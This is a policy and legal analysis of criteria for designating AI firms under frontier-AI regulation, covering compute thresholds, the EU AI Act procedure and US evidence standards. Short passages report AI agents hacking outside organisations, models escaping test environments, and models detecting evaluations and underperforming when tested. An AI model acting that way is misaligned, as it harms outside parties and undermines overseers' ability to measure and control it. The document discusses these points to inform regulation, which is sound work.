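Compute is the usual criterion because it tracks capability and is easy to apply. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could anticipate advances by tracking which companies were buying the hardware and roughly predicting a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

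Other ways of improving models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason through problems, which did better when it had longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's threshold. Thinking longer uses more inference compute, the computing power a model needs to produce answers, which training thresholds do not count. Base models have kept improving through 2026, so Caputo's view in early 2025 that there was growing evidence the era of ever-larger initial training runs was ending now looks too strong. But if other methods can make a small model dangerous, a compute threshold can fail even though large training runs still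 matter.

Companies can also dispute the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a regulator would have to settle:

- whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts;
- whether a failed run that the developer restarts counts twice;
- how to treat a model that keeps learning after release;
- whether a new model inherits the compute of an older one that helped design it.

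Developers can exploit each unsettled question. Suppose a developer needs 1.2×10^26 operations, a quarter of them to generate synthetic data. If the count excludes operations used to generate data bought from another company, the developer can buy the synthetic data and report 9×10^25.

Developers usually measure their own compute use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could provide an independent check for rented chips, but not for chips that a developer owns. Software can tell AI training from other computing jobs with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against companies trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop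 and about four more years to become widespread.

### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in two ways at once. The table starts in a year when the largest training run uses exactly 10^26 operations. It takes from Ansari the estimate that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. For illustration, it also assumes that:

- a chip performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent;
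- the price of an operation falls by a third each year;
- better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year.

The last row uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026).

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
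|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 10^26 | 4×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 | 6.4×10^27 |
| Cost of a run at the 10^26 threshold | $140 million | $93 million | $62 million | $41 million |
| Compute needed to match the starting model | 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 |
| Cost of training a match for the starting model | $140 million | $31 million | $7 million | $1.5 million |
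| Cost of running work that first cost $1 million | $1 million | $77,000 | $5,900 | $460 |

After three years, the threshold is one sixty-fourth of the frontier, and any company with $41 million to spend can cross it. Growth in chip supply also makes the threshold easier to cross. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, after three years a 10^26 run would need about a sixteenth as large a share of new chips.

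Meanwhile, a developer could match the starting model using less than 4 percent of the threshold amount of computation. Firm A's 3×10^25 operations would be enough after about 13 months. The trend in the last row adds to the problem, because a developer below the threshold could also afford to run many copies of its model or run it for much longer on each task. Epoch AI's figure is for benchmark scores, and the cost of tasks such as searching for software flaws may fall at a different rate.

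No single compute threshold can correct both errors. Raising it exempts more companies with ordinary products but also more developers like Firm A, while lowering it covers more of both. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, with periodic reviews. If frontier compute doubles every six months, its growth would offset that tenfold increase in about 20 months. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as a first filter for companies that deserve a closer look.

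### Revenue and development spending

Revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply. It is the easiest criterion to verify because accountants already calculate it and tax authorities can check it. It is a poor measure of danger, since a company that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from it, while a supermarket chain with billions in sales may use AI only to order stock. A company can also lower its revenue by delaying sales or moving them to a related business. Most tests count affiliates' revenue to address the second tactic.

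Development spending is a better sign that a company is trying to reach the frontier, and it covers laboratories that depend on investors' money. It is harder to measure because someone has to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a data centre's cost belongs to AI development. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts. Because security and evaluation count, a company near the threshold could cross it by doing more safety testing. The wording may also leave out computing power that an investor supplies for free.

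Under the bill, a developer counts as a large frontier developer only if it passes both a revenue test ($50 million) and a spending test ($1 billion) over 36 months. A lab that has trained a frontier model but earned $40 million in that period would stay in the bill's lowest tier, even if it had spent $3 billion. If passing either test were enough, the same lab would be a large frontier developer.

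The lab might not stay exempt for long, because the bill requires a new calculation on the first day of each month. If the lab now earns $2 million a month, and each month dropping out of the 36-month period brought in only $200,000, its total rises by $1.8 million a month and passes $50 million after six months. But the lab could avoid that by postponing a product, and the lost sales would be tiny compared with its $3 billion budget. The revenue test serves little purpose here, since a lab that can spend $1 billion a year can afford an audit.

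An investor that controls the lab could bring it over the threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts. But the bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading the revenue of a parent company that owns the lab directly does not count. A court might well reject that reading, but the drafters could easily fix the wording.

### Regulating companies instead of models

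Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI law should choose large developers by their own characteristics and then regulate their activities as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A lab that spent $3 billion over three years would be a borderline case. If it spent exactly $1 billion each year, it would not exceed the threshold, but if its spending were growing, the latest year's total would probably exceed it.

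Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies change more slowly than models, so a threshold based on a company's spending would need fewer updates than one based on models, and lawmakers without technical training could understand it. A high threshold would also spare startups and reserve scarce government expertise for the largest developers. Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models that are dangerous only as a group. They compare AI developers with banks, where bad management can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

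In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly want auditors to examine a company's security, decision-making and internal use of AI as well as its models, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. That is a good argument for broad duties, but it doesn't settle which companies should have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves note that a law could use a feature of a model to decide which companies are covered and then regulate the whole company.

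Bommasani and colleagues warn against measures of overall company size, such as head count. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build a very influential model, and a size test can also cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. The objection is weaker against a test based on AI research spending, which ignores the rest of a company's business, but such a test would still miss Firm A. Its training run cost about $42 million at the prices assumed above, so even ten such runs a year would leave it far below $1 billion.

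Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, is sceptical of regulating frontier development, whether the rules apply to models or companies. He thinks it is broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people apply AI, but that the difficulty of verification makes development much harder to control than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. His argument is strongest for foreign developers. An American agency can inspect a domestic company's accounts and contracts, though a secret training run would be much harder to detect.

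### Measured capability

The most direct criterion for public safety is what a model can do. An agency could designate developers whose models can find and exploit unknown software flaws in a controlled test, regardless of compute or revenue. Developers, government laboratories and independent testers can run such tests, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat them.

However, a company cannot test a model's final abilities until it has trained the model, so it cannot know in advance whether the rule will apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. They could test less, choose easy tests, or give the model too little time or too few tools to succeed. The agency could remove much of this incentive by using another criterion, such as compute, to decide whose models must be tested,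 and by having someone other than the developer run the tests.

The regulator would also have to choose between a fixed and a moving standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with new models, but an older model can fall outside it without becoming any safer. If Firm A's model can help attack a hospital today, it can still do so in two years, unless defences have improved. A fixed standard, such as success at a particular kind of cyberattack, would still cover that model but may eventually cover almost every developer.

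Capability tests would miss Firm B because the risk to job applicants depends on how the firm uses its supplier's model, not on how well the model can carry out cyberattacks.

### Users, sector and stakes

The number of users measures how far a failure could spread. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU for very large online platforms, and H.R. 8094 sets one of 10 million for foundation models. Companies can count the accounts on services they run, but developers of open-weight models often can't count their users because anyone can copy the model and run it elsewhere.

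For Firm B, the agency would have to decide who counts as a user. Employers, not the 30 million applicants, use the hiring software. A test based on registered users might count only a few thousand and miss everyone the software can harm. A better measure would be the number of people about whom the system makes or guides a decision. Firm B could still try to divide its business among several companies, so the rule should count affiliates here too.

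User counts alone also don't distinguish harmless uses from serious ones. A recipe app may have 50 million users, while a model that helps design a virus is dangerous if even one user intends harm. An agency can judge the stakes better by sector, because a wrong answer about a job, a loan or medical treatment can do lasting damage. But outsiders may not know how a deployer uses a system, which was the difficulty with the New York law.

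Sector tests can cover far too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to employment and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it might have applied to an employer that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition can avoid that result but is easier to evade. If a rule covers only systems that "decide", a company can call its system's scores advice and have a manager confirm them.

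### Autonomy and access

An AI system's autonomy and access indicate how much damage it could do before anyone notices. A system that can run code, send money or delete files may do more than one that only answers questions. In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk.

This criterion can identify dangers that can't be seen from the number of customers. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The cases raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A model under test may have no customers, so a designation rule should count the access a developer gives the model during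 testing and internal use.

The company running the system can list its permissions, and an auditor can compare the list with activity logs. A requirement for human approval is easier to fake. An employee who has to approve 2,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Permissions can also change within minutes, far faster than an agency can amend a rule. Used alone, the criterion wrongly includes an agent that only sorts email but misses a chatbot that gives expert help with a biological weapon.

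### The EU's combination of criteria

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with individual designation. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models classified as having "systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

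Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider must substantiate that argument, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider fails to give notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

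The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission must still assess the matter before designating the model.

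Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider. The opening criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values in a model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images.

The annex also covers test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. Bommasani and colleagues note that having 10,000 registered business users can be evidence of a model's high impact on the EU market. The Commission has to make an overall assessment, and the annex has no formula for weighing the criteria. That lets the Commission respond to an unusual model but makes its decisions hard to predict.

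After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider if the provider has objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission may refuse. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The Commission's updated text of the Act marks no changes to Article 52. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role and delayed the duties for many high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. No official notice of an individual designation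 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how the Commission would weigh the criteria in a contested case. The Commission also has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2.

If Firm A offers its model in the EU, it has to notify the Commission, because its training compute was three times the threshold. Firm B cannot receive this kind of designation because it does not provide a model. Firm C's position depends partly on the EU's rules for companies that modify other companies' models. Even if all 400 of its banks depend on it, that is far fewer than 10,000 business users.

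The EU procedure is a better design than a fixed compute threshold alone. Companies can tell early from their compute use whether a model is likely to be covered. They can then rebut the presumption of coverage if the model is harmless, and regulators can designate a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. A US legislature could copy all three features for developers, but it would need a different approach for deployers.

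### The three firms under each criterion

The tests in this table are examples, using numbers from existing laws and proposals where possible.

| Criterion and sample test | Firm A: distilled model | Firm B: hiring | Firm C: lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 operations | No; 3×10^25 | No; trains nothing | No on its own compute; perhaps if the original model's counts |
| Revenue above $500 million a year | No; $80 million | Depends on its accounts | Depends on its accounts |
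| AI development spending above $1 billion a year | Almost certainly no | Almost certainly no | Almost certainly no |
| Frontier-level ability in cyberattack tests | Yes, if tests confirm it | Its supplier's model may pass | Depends on the original model |
| More than 10,000 business users | Depends on its customers | Only if it serves that many employers | No; 400 banks |
| Decisions about more than 10 million people a year | Depends on its customers | Yes; 30 million | Yes, if the banks average more than 25,000 each |
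| Use in employment or lending | No, unless it enters those markets | Yes | Yes |
| Can act without meaningful human approval | Depends on the tools it provides | Yes, if it rejects people automatically | Yes, if it refuses loans automatically |

No single row clearly covers all three firms. Adding a spending test to the compute and revenue tests in current frontier laws would not help, because all three depend on a model that another company paid to develop.

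### Single, joint and alternative tests

An agency can designate companies that meet a single test, all of several tests, or any one of several. Requiring companies to meet all of the tests covers fewer harmless companies but misses more risky ones than requiring them to meet any one.

Suppose there are 20 risky companies and 1,000 harmless ones. The agency has two tests, and each misses 20 percent of the risky companies and wrongly includes 10 percent of the harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

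| Rule | Risky companies covered | Harmless companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 16 of 20 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Both tests required | About 13 of 20 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Either test enough | About 19 of 20 | 190 of 1,000 |

Different tests often misclassify the same firms. Firm A's compute and spending are both low because distillation requires little of either. Adding a spending test as an alternative to the compute test would therefore not cover Firm A, but adding a capability test would.

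Joint tests are also easier to game, since a company only has to fail the easiest one. The lab that spent $3 billion could avoid the FRONTIER Act's large tier by holding back some sales. A company would have to fail all four of H.R. 8094's alternative tests to stay outside that bill. The drawback of alternative tests is that they cover many more companies, which matters less under H.R. 8094 partly because its duties are light. An agency imposing yearly audits has more reason to worry about covering the 190 harmless companies.

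A sensible compromise is to set joint criteria for each kind of harm and designate any firm that meets all the criteria for at least one kind. The agency could cover developers that both train a model with more than 10^25 operations and have a model that shows dangerous cyber or weapons abilities in a government test. Separately, it could cover companies that use AI in hiring decisions and affect more than 10 million applicants a year. A third class could be suppliers of lending models that more than 200 banks rely on. Each designated firm would then fall into the class that matches its risk, and low-risk products such as recipe apps would not be covered.

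The thresholds would still need regular review. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer could match the original 10^26-operation model with fewer than 10^25 operations after a little over two years. The compute filter would then exclude a future developer like Firm A before anyone tested its model, so the agency would need the power to lower the compute threshold.

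## What evidence a designation needs

After choosing its criteria, an agency must still show that the companies meeting them are about as risky as frontier developers. The model clause lets the agency designate a class only "if it finds, on substantial evidence," that this is true. The amount of evidence required depends on two standards that people often confuse.

### Convincing the agency and convincing a court

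The standard of proof, which sets how sure the agency must be before it acts, is separate from the standard of review, which sets how closely a court checks the agency's work afterwards.

| Standard | Who applies it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause | Agency | Do the facts give a sensible reason to think so, even if it may turn out to be wrong? |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Agency | Is it more likely than not? |
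| Arbitrary and capricious | Court | Did the agency consider the relevant factors and explain its choice rationally? |
| Substantial evidence | Court | Could a reasonable person reach this finding on the whole record? |

If officials think there is a 60 percent chance that Firm A's class presents a comparable risk, their finding meets a preponderance standard. A judge who puts the chance at 40 percent might still have to uphold the finding, because a reasonable person could have reached it. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) that substantial evidence can be less than the weight of the evidence, and that the same record can support two opposite conclusions. But if the officials put the chance at 40 percent, they cannot meet a preponderance standard by arguing that someone else might reasonably have put it at 60.

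Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 706) sets the standards of review. It reserves the substantial-evidence standard for trial-like formal proceedings and other cases that an agency decides on the record of a hearing required by statute. By default, courts review ordinary notice-and-comment rules under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The act has no general standard of proof for such rules, so an agency must look to the statute that gives it power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, needs only "reasonable cause" to put a risky finance company under supervision. In formal hearings, the default standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981).

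A legislature can require substantial evidence for a notice-and-comment rule, as the model clause does. Courts disagree about how much this differs from the usual arbitrary-or-capricious test. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit concluded that both standards require the same factual support, and the Congressional Research Service says the difference "appears nominal". The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has treated substantial evidence as the stricter test, reasoning that Congress chose those words because it wanted closer scrutiny. A Texas developer might therefore have a better chance of overturning its designation in the Fifth Circuit than in the D.C. Circuit.

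The model clause does not specify how certain the agency must be. A court would probably require the agency to find that a comparable risk more likely than not exists, because the court in the leading case on risk findings took that approach to a workplace safety law.

### How courts have applied the standards

That case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene can cause leukaemia, and OSHA reasoned that industry had to prove a given level was safe. An industry witness estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career.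 OSHA rejected the estimate but did not produce its own.

Justice Stevens's lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. It required OSHA to show, on substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk. Only two other justices joined the part setting out that requirement. Justice Powell wrote separately but also thought OSHA had failed to meet its burden of proof, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

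In this test, "more likely than not" applies to the existence of the risk, not to the harm. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance. An AI agency could therefore find that there is probably a small but real chance of Firm A's customers carrying out a mass-casualty attack, without having to find that they probably will. Stevens also let OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, partly because the workplace statute allowed it to use the "best available evidence". The model clause has no such phrase, and a drafter should add one.

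*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned how an agency reasons from weak evidence. The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It repealed the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. All nine justices found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

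Five U.S. Supreme Court justices also rejected the agency's reasoning about seatbelts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts. The Court accepted that the agency could question whether those drivers were typical. But the agency could not just cite "substantial uncertainty"; it had to explain what the evidence showed and how that led to its decision.

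An AI agency would have similar freedom to judge how well a laboratory test predicts real attacks. If it rejected an obvious lighter option, such as incident reports without an audit, it would need to explain why. It would not always have to commission new research. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld looser media ownership rules despite little data on their effects, because the FCC had asked for evidence of harm and received almost none.

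Courts give agencies the most latitude when they review predictions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore G. & E. Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed for licensing purposes that permanently stored nuclear waste would leak nothing into the environment. The Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission had openly discussed how water might enter a storage site, including through a geological fault or a meteor strike. It had also overestimated other releases, so its estimate of total releases was still cautious.

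The nuclear decision also helps an AI agency because the Commission had assessed waste once for all power plants instead of separately for each licence. An agency could likewise study distillation once for a whole class. It should expect somewhat less deference, though, because the zero-leak assumption was one figure in a table with a limited purpose, while a designation directly imposes duties. A new AI regulator would also have much less experience to support its predictions.

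The Fifth Circuit decision on asbestos shows how a rule can fail even when the danger is well established. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned asbestos, which causes cancer, from most products. The statute called for the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, but the EPA had compared a ban only with leaving things as they were. The court also found serious faults in the agency's evidence:

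- The EPA disclosed its method for estimating exposure to some products only after the hearings had closed.
- It counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and treated later ones as "unquantified benefits". On its own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million.
- It used the number of people exposed to calculate the harm, then cited that number again as a further reason for the ban.

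The EPA could have tried again with a better record, but as Rothschild (2024) recounts, it stopped using the statute to prohibit chemicals, and people came to regard the law as having no practical force. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. An agency could easily repeat the double counting with Firm B by multiplying the error rate of the firm's hiring software by 30 million applicants and then naming the firm's size as an additional danger.

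In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend an air pollution plan for 23 states while a legal challenge continued. The EPA had not adequately answered commenters who asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, as a dozen later did. If an AI agency's estimate for nine developers depends mostly on two of them, commenters will ask whether it holds without those two, and the agency should answer them.

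The Supreme Court was much more deferential to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for not fully considering the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and the majority told judges to uphold agency choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness", as JD Supra reports.

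It is uncertain how far this deference reaches. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard for environmental reviews, modified it or created a new one. Courts may defer less to a rule that imposes duties, because environmental reviews only inform a decision. Glicksman's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* contrasts the decision with the Court's growing hostility to agencies elsewhere.

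A Harvard Law Review comment, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), criticises the Court for giving little guidance on when it will defer. The environmental statute requires a "detailed" study. The Court treated the meaning of that word as a question of law for judges, but mostly left it to the agency to decide whether a particular study was detailed enough. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide what "comparable" means, but they might likewise defer to the agency on whether Firm A's class fits that meaning. The agency should therefore publish its definition separately from its factual findings, so that a judge can reject the definition without throwing out the test results.

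### What capability tests can prove

The evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues cited an international expert group that had sorted the risks into two categories. Scams, biased decisions, unreliable answers and privacy violations had already caused well-documented harm, while the evidence for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete. Firm B's risk to job applicants was therefore better documented than Firm A's risk to public safety, although Firm A fits the purpose of frontier laws much better. The evidence on hacking has since become stronger, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have hacked outside organisations.

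For Firm A, the agency would start by testing models for capabilities. Completing a task in a test is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model might succeed under other conditions, such as better tools, more time or different instructions.

Bommasani and colleagues collect several results from 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

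Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a company deciding whether to take precautions, but an agency could not rely on it to designate Firm A's class. If the agency designated the class because it could not rule out a danger, it would repeat OSHA's mistake in the Benzene case by leaving companies to prove that they were safe.

The agency also needs to know how much a model adds to what people can already do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend concentrating on this "marginal risk", for instance by comparing a model with a search engine. In a useful trial, one group of volunteers would use Firm A's model, another would use a search engine and the best free models, and both would attempt the same simulated attack. If both groups did equally well, Firm A's model would add little risk, even if its score was high.

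According to Bommasani and colleagues, models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may underestimate the harm a model could do after release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger obstacle to proving that it is safe than to proving that it is dangerous. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, it has that capability whether or not it recognised the test. Recognition could still distort the comparison that the model clause requires. If frontier models underperform when they detect a test and Firm A's model does not, Firm A will look closer to the frontier than it is. The agency should try to disguise its tests and look for signs of detection in every model it compares.

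A test of one model is also weak evidence about other developers' models. Suppose the agency picks five distilled models at random from a large class and all five prove dangerous. It can then be 95 percent confident that at least 55 percent of the class is dangerous, because if the share were lower, all five would prove dangerous less than one time in 20. In practice, the sample would probably not be random, since the agency would test the models it could get. The agency could avoid this problem by making a test result part of the definition of the class, so that a developer falls within it only if its own model exceeds the danger threshold.

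### Incidents, audits and studies of use

Incident reports record what has happened outside the laboratory. Ten reports might mean that a product is dangerous, or that it is widely used and its developer reports incidents honestly, so the agency also needs to know how much people use it. Firm A may have no reports, because the state laws require them only for frontier models.

A record without catastrophes would be weak evidence of safety. If ten developers operate for two years without one, the record covers 20 company-years. Even if each company had a 14 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing none. If the annual chance were 1 percent, the record would very probably show none.

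The U.S. Supreme Court opinion in the Benzene case suggests a way to fill such gaps. Justice Stevens pointed out that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below the legal limit, then use the results to check whether the limit was right. A legislature could similarly require incident reports from developers well below the compute threshold, without imposing the other frontier duties on them.

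Audits can establish whether a company has the safeguards it describes and whether its staff follow them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a change to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A designation rule would probably take more than a year to write, so an agency should use audits to establish facts that change slowly, such as whether developers in the class monitor misuse at all, and to decide later whether an individual company has become safe enough to leave the class.

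The agency would have difficulty getting the audits, because Illinois will require them only from large frontier developers, and companies that volunteer are likely to be the more careful ones. Unless the legislature lets the agency demand information before it designates anyone, the record may contain very little about the developers that most concern the agency.

Studies of how people use AI are most helpful for Firm B, because its possible errors are frequent and easy to count. If its software passes about 20 percent of applicants on to employers, records of about 25,000 applicants from each of two groups would normally be enough to detect a difference of one percentage point in their pass rates. Firm B screens that many people in less than a day. Explaining the difference is harder, because the agency would need to compare equally qualified applicants or submit matched applications. For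 Firm C, which sells its lending model to 400 banks, the agency would mainly need contracts and bank records that show how heavily each bank relies on the model.

For risks like Firm A's, the agency would also have to rely on expert judgment. That is legitimate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. But they also report that some experts thought large-scale harm from hacking, biological attacks or loss of control was decades away, while others thought it could happen within months. Under the substantial evidence standard, an agency can side with one group if it explains why. Instead of asking experts whether Firm A is dangerous, the agency would get more useful answers by asking about each step separately, such as how many attackers would try and how many would get past the safeguards.

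### Evidence the agency cannot publish

Some of the best evidence would be dangerous or illegal to publish. It may include details of simulated attacks and companies' trade secrets, and a federal official who reveals trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. California exempts the incident reports that companies file under SB 53 from its public records law, but starting in 2027 the state must publish anonymised, combined information about them each year.

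A federal agency has to disclose the data behind a rule. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit sent back part of a rule on internet service over power lines because the FCC had blacked out parts of studies it relied on. An agency regulating AI could use confidential reports to decide where to look, but it would then have to confirm what it found with evidence it can publish.

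An absolute rule against private data would go too far, because it would stop an AI agency from using most tests of dangerous abilities. In 2018 the EPA proposed to limit its use of studies whose underlying data were not public. Writing in a Florida State University law journal, Kang criticised the proposal for misrepresenting how scientists work. A federal court threw out the final version in 2021.

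If the agency publishes its test methods and scores but withholds the working attack, a second laboratory could repeat the test and publish whether it got the same result. The agency could also let outside experts working for the affected companies examine the full material at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for auditors, who would publish a redacted report and, in some cases, give regulators the full one.

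A statute could also let the agency show secret evidence to a judge alone. The 1977 emergency powers law at issue in the tariff case allows this for classified information. Companies reasonably object that they cannot answer evidence they have not seen, and judges may prefer not to rely on it. When the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned in January 2025, it relied only on the public record, although the government had filed classified evidence. An AI agency should therefore build a public record that can support the designation on its own.

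### A finding for Firm A's class

The agency could set out its finding for Firm A's class as a chain of seven statements. All the test results and costs in this outline are invented.

1. **Class.** The class consists of developers that have distilled a model using more than 10^25 operations, if the model completes at least 50 of the 100 simulated cyberattacks in the agency's test.
2. **Baseline.** The frontier models now on the market complete between 55 and 80.
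3. **Ability.** Under the same conditions, Firm A's model completes 61.
4. **Added help.** Volunteers with moderate computing skills complete 30 percent of the attacks with Firm A's model, but only 8 percent with a search engine and freely available models.
5. **Opportunity.** People who want to carry out attacks can get access to the class's models, and the developers' safeguards stop few of them.
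6. **Risk.** It is more likely than not that the class presents a significant risk of an attack causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and that this risk is close to that of current frontier developers.
7. **Alternatives.** Incident reports alone would not reduce the risk enough. The full duties would cost a company like Firm A about $1.5 million a year, or just under 2 percent of its revenue.

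The agency can establish the second, third and fourth statements by testing. The seventh requires ordinary economic analysis. The argument is weakest between the fifth and the sixth, where the agency moves from what a model can do to how likely somebody is to use it that way. The judge in the MetLife case faulted regulators for skipping a similar step.

The risk a firm presents depends heavily on its safeguards. Suppose one user in 100,000 attempts a serious attack. A frontier developer with 100 million users then faces 1,000 attempts, and if its safeguards block 99 percent of them, 10 get through. Firm A has a million users and faces 10 attempts. If its safeguards block only 20 percent, eight get through, and its risk is comparable. If they block 90 percent, one gets through, and Firm A presents a tenth of the frontier developer's risk even though its model is equally capable.

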